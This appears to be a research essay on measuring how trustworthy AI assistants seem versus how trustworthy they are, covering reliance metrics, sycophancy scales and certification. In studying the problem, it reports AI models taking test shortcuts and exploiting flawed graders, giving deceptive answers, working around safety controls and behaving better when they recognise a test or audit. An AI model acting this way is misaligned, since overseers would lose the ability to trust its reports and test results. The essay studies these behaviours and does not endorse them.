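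If these numbers held elsewhere, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised in half of its runs would show shortcuts in about 20% of runs overall (half of 7% plus half of 34%), compared with 34% of the runs in which it did not recognise the test. Fable 5.1 would score much worse on the same test, but its score would be a better guide to its ordinary behaviour.

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, in which case Fable 5.2 was partly just better at taking the hint. And the effect may be specific to obvious traps. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaw. peralice's impression was that it made false or exaggerated claims and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, even though it scored far better on the traps.

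### Training models to report honestly

When a developer knows what a model did, it can directly reward the model for reporting it honestly. OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card describes giving the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. When OpenAI then asked questions about images it had removed, GPT-5 answered confidently 9% of the time, compared with about 87% for the earlier o3 model. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's answers as deceptive and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. The monitor reads the chain of thought, so it will miss deception that leaves no trace there.

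OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate "confession" after its answer, listing any instructions it broke (Joglekar et al., 2025, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*). The confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

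The 4.4% figure combines how often the model misbehaved with how often it then failed to confess. It could mean that a model breaks its instructions in 44% of cases and confesses to nine breaches in ten, or that it breaks them in 10% of cases and confesses to just over half. Joglekar and colleagues found that the model often confessed honestly, but training improved this only modestly. A confession cannot reveal an error that the model has not noticed, so confessions would have helped more with Epoch AI's reruns than with the weak papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

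Getting models to state their reasons has proved harder. In a 2025 study, Anthropic rewarded a model for correct answers on difficult problems, hoping that a model that needed its reasoning more would also report it more faithfully. The model at first acknowledged hints more often, but the rate soon levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Anthropic's results from September 2026 are mixed. In its automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure, more often following instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a few related incidents made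 up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Because a model can become more honest about finished work while becoming more willing to say false things on request, an overseer who wants to rely on a model's summaries should look for tests of how honestly it reports its own work.

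## Measuring the gap between apparent and actual trustworthiness

To find the gap between apparent and actual trustworthiness, a tester has to measure both how much people trust a system's answers and how accurate those same answers are. The Oxford researchers measured their warm models' accuracy but not whether people believed them. The Stanford researchers measured how much people trusted a flattering chatbot but could not tell whether its verdicts were right.

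### From the system to the judgement

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues) proposes a trustworthiness assessment model, which describes how people form an opinion of a system. People combine cues, such as a published accuracy figure, a company logo or the tone of an answer, into a judgement the paper calls perceived trustworthiness.

Users can misjudge a system's trustworthiness in four ways. A cue may be irrelevant, meaning that it has little connection with trustworthiness. A relevant cue may be unavailable, as when a company keeps its test results private. Users may miss an available cue, perhaps because it sits behind an obscure link, or notice it but give it the wrong weight. Users misjudge chatbots mainly because irrelevant cues, such as a friendly tone, are easy to notice and users give them a lot of weight.

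In this model, actual trustworthiness depends partly on the person. A diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who would do better. A system that classifies melanomas with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin is trustworthy for a light-skinned patient who requires 90% accuracy, but not for a dark-skinned patient with the same requirement. A tester therefore has to decide whose task and whose standard to use before measuring anything.

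A careful user can overrate a system because the cues that would have revealed its weakness were missing. In such cases, Schlicker and colleagues would make those cues available rather than blame the user for poor calibration.

### Whether people weigh cues by what they predict

Schlicker and colleagues built on the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they cannot see directly. Researchers use the model to compare how well each cue predicts the truth with how strongly it influences people's judgments.

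Suppose an assistant gives 200 answers and 80% of them are right. Half the answers have a friendly tone, and 40% cite a source that supports the main claim.

| Cue | Right answers, with and without the cue | Answers users accept, with and without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 80% and 80% | 92% and 74% |
| Supporting source | 95% and 70% | 86% and 81% |

A friendly tone makes users 18 percentage points more likely to accept an answer, but it does not predict whether the answer is right. A supporting source raises the chance that an answer is right by 25 points, but users accept such answers only 5 points more often. A developer would learn from these results that users need help noticing good sources, which an overall trust score would not reveal.

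With many cues, researchers use the lens model equation:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + a term for whatever the measured cues leave out

Here r is the correlation between people's judgements and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the cues could predict the truth with the best weights, and Rₛ measures how consistently people's judgements follow the cues. G, the matching index, measures how closely people's weights match the best ones. If Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.8 and G is 0.9, the first part of the equation comes to 0.43. If G falls to 0.2 because people follow the wrong cues, it comes to 0.10, even though the answers contain as much information as before and people are just as consistent.

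AI judges can have this problem too. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The models had the information but misused it when they answered, so a capable model can still be a poor judge.

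### Trust questionnaires and reliance

Researchers have several ways to measure the human side of the gap, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What the tester records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | How much people say they trust the system | Whether they act on its answers |
| Reliance | How often people follow its answers | Whether those answers were right |
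| Appropriate reliance | How often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones | Which mistake they made, if the tester reports a single figure |
| False acceptance rate | The share of wrong answers that people accept | How many answers were wrong, and how many right ones people rejected |
| Scale of perceived sycophancy | How flattering and agreeable the system seems | Whether the user deserved the agreement |

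It can be unclear what even a widely used questionnaire measures. Schlicker and colleagues criticise one by Jian and colleagues (2000) for mixing statements about trustworthiness ("The system has integrity") with statements about trust ("I can trust the system") and statements about neither ("I am familiar with the system").

People may not separate trust, trustworthiness and accuracy even when researchers do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK saw an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each one, they rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for good estimates. Participants found it hard to tell the three apart, and their ratings did not move closer to the system's real performance as they saw more cases.

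The only kind of introduction that reliably improved the ratings of individual cases warned participants that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction a lot. But the set of 15 cases that people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. A tester should therefore compare people's trust with the system's accuracy on the answers they saw, since its average accuracy may be quite different.

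Another weakness of questions about future behaviour is that people may not act on their answers. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* points out that people who say they would use an AI's health information may never change a habit, check a claim or consult a doctor.

Reliance is closer to what matters, but it isn't a substitute for trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because asking a person was socially harder. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people rely on a system to save time or effort. A convenient assistant could therefore gain users who still have a low opinion of it.

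Measuring several things together is better than relying on one measure. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers, some with only the source document and some with an added explanation from a language model. The explanation made people accept more answers, trust the AI more and become worse at detecting its errors. Yet they did not say they trusted the explanation more than the document, so a researcher who asked only about the explanation would have concluded that it had no effect on trust.

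### Appropriate reliance

People rely on an AI system appropriately when they accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. The simplest method counts how often users accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). However, it credits users with recognising good advice even when they already knew the answer.

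Ten of the experiments avoided this by asking people for their own answer first and then looking at cases where the AI disagreed. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a user starts with a wrong answer to 40 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 28 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 70%. She also starts with the right answer to 10 questions that the AI gets wrong, but keeps her answer on only four, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She benefits from the AI's good advice but often follows its bad advice too.

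These measures suit questions on which people already have an opinion. They are less useful for questions about, say, a rare disease the user has never heard of, and they leave out cases where the user and the AI are both wrong. Asking for an answer first can also change the result. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to a judgement before seeing it. Chatbot users seldom do that, so such an experiment may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use. A tester could ask only half the participants for a first answer and check whether the other half accept more errors.

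### Scales of perceived sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* is meant for conversations with no known right answer. Raters read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and score the chatbot on eight statements, such as "Showed excessive flattery". The statements fall into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (trying too hard to please) and excitement.

The groups relate to trust differently. In two samples of nearly 300 people, participants trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was almost uncorrelated with trust. These effects would partly cancel out in a single sycophancy score. A developer could also lower that score by removing the fawning that people dislike while leaving the agreement that does them more harm.

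The scale has two limitations. Raters read other people's conversations, and flattery may be easier to recognise when it is aimed at someone else. The statements about agreement also cannot distinguish a chatbot that gives in from one that agrees with a user who is right.

Three language models applied the scale to 838 conversations and easily separated a flattering chatbot from a challenging one. The paper presents this as evidence that language models can replace human raters. But on excitement, GPT-4 gave the flattering chatbot 4.92 out of 5 and the challenging one 2.76, while people who read conversations from the same collection gave them 3.93 and 3.51. The models' scores may reflect one overall impression of each chatbot rather than a separate judgment on each statement. The models seem good enough to rank chatbots, but less reliable for showing which part of sycophancy has changed.

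### Testing one cue at a time

A developer could test the effect of warmth, or any other cue, in five steps.

1. Choose questions that have known answers and resemble what users will ask. Include enough that the assistant gets wrong, because only wrong answers can reveal false acceptance.

2. Take one set of answers, right and wrong, and write each in two styles with the same facts. Any difference in acceptance must then come from the style. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) followed this principle by adding references, explanations and other cues at random, independently of the information in the answer.

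3. Have each version of the assistant write its own answers to the same questions, and grade them without knowing which version wrote which. This step shows whether making the assistant warmer also made it less accurate. People should check a sample of any automated grades. In the Oxford experiment, two of the researchers graded 235 answers themselves, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with one of them 90% of the time and with the other 86%.

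4. Show both sets of answers to people who can't look up the truth, and have them decide which answers to act on, with a small reward for good decisions. Feedback should wait until the end, since ordinary users seldom get any. Questions about trust can follow.

5. Repeat the test with a sad user, with a user who states a false belief, and with a user who challenges the answer. Record accuracy and acceptance again after the challenge, because an assistant that backs down may change both.

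Steps 2 and 3 test for different problems. If users accept an answer more often in the warm style when the facts are identical, the cause is how they read it. If the warm assistant also gets more answers wrong, those errors come from the model, and helping users read more carefully won't remove them.

The effect of a cue can reverse as the cue increases. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied both the length and the correctness of answers. People recognized right answers as correct 81% of the time at medium length, and less often when the answers were shorter or longer. A test that compared only short answers with long ones would not have shown this pattern.

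### An example with 200 answers

Suppose a plain and a warm version of an assistant each answer the same 200 questions in their own words, and users decide which answers to act on.

| | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 170 (85%) | 155 (77.5%) |
| Right answers that users accept | 150 | 145 |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 12 of 30 | 27 of 45 |
| All answers that users accept | 162 (81%) | 172 (86%) |
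| Acceptance minus accuracy | −4 points | +8.5 points |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 60% |
| Good decisions (right answers accepted, wrong ones rejected) | 168 (84%) | 163 (81.5%) |

Users trust the plain version slightly too little and the warm version too much. The gap between user acceptance and accuracy shifts by 12.5 points from the plain version to the warm one. The warm version's lower accuracy accounts for 7.5 of those points, and users' greater acceptance of it accounts for the other 5.

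Users of the warm version also act on 15 more wrong answers than users of the plain version. If they had accepted 40% of its errors, as users of the plain version did, they would have acted on 18, or six more. The other nine come from their accepting a larger share of errors. Yet the share of good decisions falls by only 2.5 points, because these users also reject fewer right answers. A company that reported only the 2.5-point drop could describe the change as minor.

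Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate a greater readiness to accept answers from a poorer ability to tell right from wrong:

sensitivity = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity falls from about 1.44 to 1.27. Readiness to accept, the average of the same two z values, rises from 0.47 to 0.89. Users of the warm version are a little worse at spotting errors, but the larger change is that they accept more of its output, whether right or wrong.

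These results would still need a bigger test because, if a user judged each answer once, the difference between 12 of 30 and 27 of 45 could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60%, a tester needs roughly 95 wrong answers from each version. An assistant that is right 85% of the time would have to answer more than 600 questions to give that many wrong answers. The tester could choose harder questions instead, but participants who see too many errors may become more suspicious than ordinary users.

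### How a gap of zero can hide random acceptance

Now suppose an assistant gets 160 of 200 answers right, and two groups of users each accept 160 answers.

| | Discerning users | Users who accept at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 152 of 160 | 128 of 160 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Acceptance minus accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 80% |

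Both groups have a trust gap of zero, but the second group's choices about which answers to trust were no better than random. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses caused by relying on a system too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. The calibration and discrimination gaps make a similar distinction for people's confidence ratings. Telling users how accurate the assistant is could correct how often they rely on it, but would not help them identify its wrong answers.

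The framework also compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. In the example with the plain assistant, someone who accepted all 200 answers without reading them would have made 170 good decisions, two more than the users who judged each one. Judging each answer as those users did is better than accepting them all only if acting on a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. That is usually true of drug doses but may not be true of film recommendations, so a tester should say how much harm each kind of mistake does.

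### Advice with no agreed answer

Nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate for advice about whether to leave a job or forgive a friend, and asking users whether the advice seemed accurate is a poor substitute. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review the output of systems whose accuracy never changed. Participants thought the system got worse over time when the task was to find objects in pictures, which has a right answer, but thought it improved when the task was to pick the words that best showed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. If people become more approving over time when there is no clear answer, a chatbot's ratings for personal advice could rise even if the advice doesn't improve.

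A tester can check whether users follow advice regardless of its quality by assigning the advice at random. Suppose two options are equally defensible, and the assistant recommends one by coin toss. If 70% of users choose the recommended option, their agreement is no evidence that the advice was good. The e-book experiment worked similarly, since the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. Naveed and Fain test the assistant instead of the user by telling each conflict from both sides to see whether the assistant's verdict depends on who is speaking.

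Advice also contains parts people can check. A recommendation to leave a job may include claims about notice periods or unemployment benefits, and a reader can see whether the assistant considered a partner who shares the user's rent. An assistant can score well on these parts and still give unwise advice, but errors in them are a good reason to doubt the rest.

### Honesty and loyalty

An accurate assistant can still be dishonest or serve someone else's interests, and users are bad at noticing either. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant followed instructions to argue for the wrong answer in four conversations, and participants learned the right answer after each one. They noticed that it was often wrong, but rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Users'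 answers to questionnaires about a chatbot's honesty are therefore weak evidence of whether it is honest.

Looking inside a model can show that it has the right information, but this doesn't prove that its false answers are lies. Laubrock also tested whether models could judge the truth of statements containing a negation. Several models answered poorly before they were trained as assistants, although classifiers could read the truth from their activations almost perfectly. Further training corrected the answers. This looks more like a failure to use information than an attempt to deceive. To show that a model is dishonest, a tester would also need evidence that its false answers change with what the model or its owner stands to gain.

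Loyalty is easier to test because a tester can change who benefits while keeping the user's needs the same. Suppose 100 travellers ask an assistant for a hotel, and it recommends the Grand to 30 of them when no hotel pays a commission. If the tester then tells the assistant that the Grand pays a commission, and it recommends the Grand to 65 of the same travellers, the commission has raised the Grand's share of recommendations by 35 percentage points.

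### Work that overseers cannot check

When an overseer cannot tell which answers are wrong, the false acceptance rate is unknown. Developers can estimate it by planting known errors and counting how many the overseer catches, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, particularly if training has removed the mistakes that reviewers notice. Developers can also use reviewers who have less time or expertise than the task requires, as Wen and colleagues did with long passages, and have better-informed people check the result. They then have to assume that what fools hurried reviewers on a checkable task resembles what will fool experts on a harder one.

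Comparing the errors found by two independent reviewers can also give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by comparing two rounds of captures. If one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The reviewers have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are convincing enough to fool both reviewers, which is the problem with a model trained to satisfy reviewers.

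Automated judges also need testing, and reading their explanations isn't enough. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labeled answers and stories as written by a person, a language model or an unknown source. The two AI judges consistently preferred work with the human label, followed by the language model label and then the unknown one, but their explanations almost never mentioned the label. An overseer would have found little sign of this bias in the explanations, but could detect it by swapping the labels and running the judge again.

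### Independent certification

Few users could run any of these tests. They might instead look for a certificate from an independent body that has run them, much as people rely on safety certificates for cars. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for this. The Digital Trust Council, which published the report, itself promotes certification.

The argument begins with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims equally, and a company that pays for careful testing cannot recover the cost. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and potential plaintiffs information they can use against it, while a company that publishes little avoids that risk. In Bacharach and Gambetta's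 terms, a good sign of trustworthiness must cost an untrustworthy company more than a trustworthy one, but disclosure can cost the trustworthy company more.

A certificate can reverse those costs if a bad product usually fails the audit or needs expensive repairs to pass. How much a buyer learns from the certificate depends on how often bad products pass the audit. Suppose half the assistants on the market are good, and an audit passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A certified assistant then has an 82% chance of being good. If the audit instead passes 60% of the bad ones, that chance falls to 60%.

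Repeated attempts make the certificate less reliable too. If developers can try three times and report only a pass, about 49% of the bad assistants will pass, and a certified assistant's chance of being good drops to about 67%. A certifier could prevent this by publishing failures as well as passes. It would also have to deal with models that recognise an audit and behave better during it, and with its own incentive to be lenient if the companies it audits can choose another certifier.

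Certificates can mislead people even when the audit is sound. Schlicker and colleagues warn that users who see a "trustworthy AI" label may assume it covers their own requirements and check no further. A respected certifier's name could also raise trust in a system, whether or not the audit was thorough. In *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, people who saw an institution's name beside medical information found the information more trustworthy if they trusted the institution, while familiarity with the institution made little difference.

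Someone also has to decide what the audit covers. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that most concentrated on technical properties at the expense of social and ethical ones. It describes trustworthiness as contested and shaped by those with the power to define it. If developers had that power, they might favour a standard based on accuracy and security. A holiday assistant that steers users towards hotels that pay to be recommended could pass such a standard.

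Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to consider how a system affects its users as well as its test scores, and to keep monitoring it after release. Monitoring is essential for chatbots because a developer can change one overnight. A certificate issued to GPT-4o in early April 2025 would not have described the flattering version that replaced it for a few days later that month. Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving some cues an expiry date, and a chatbot's certificate could expire whenever the developer updates the model. It could also list the tasks it covers and the false acceptance rate for each, including the rate among users who are upset or mistaken. A developer could lower that rate by making the assistant's errors easier to notice, but a warmer tone alone would probably raise it.
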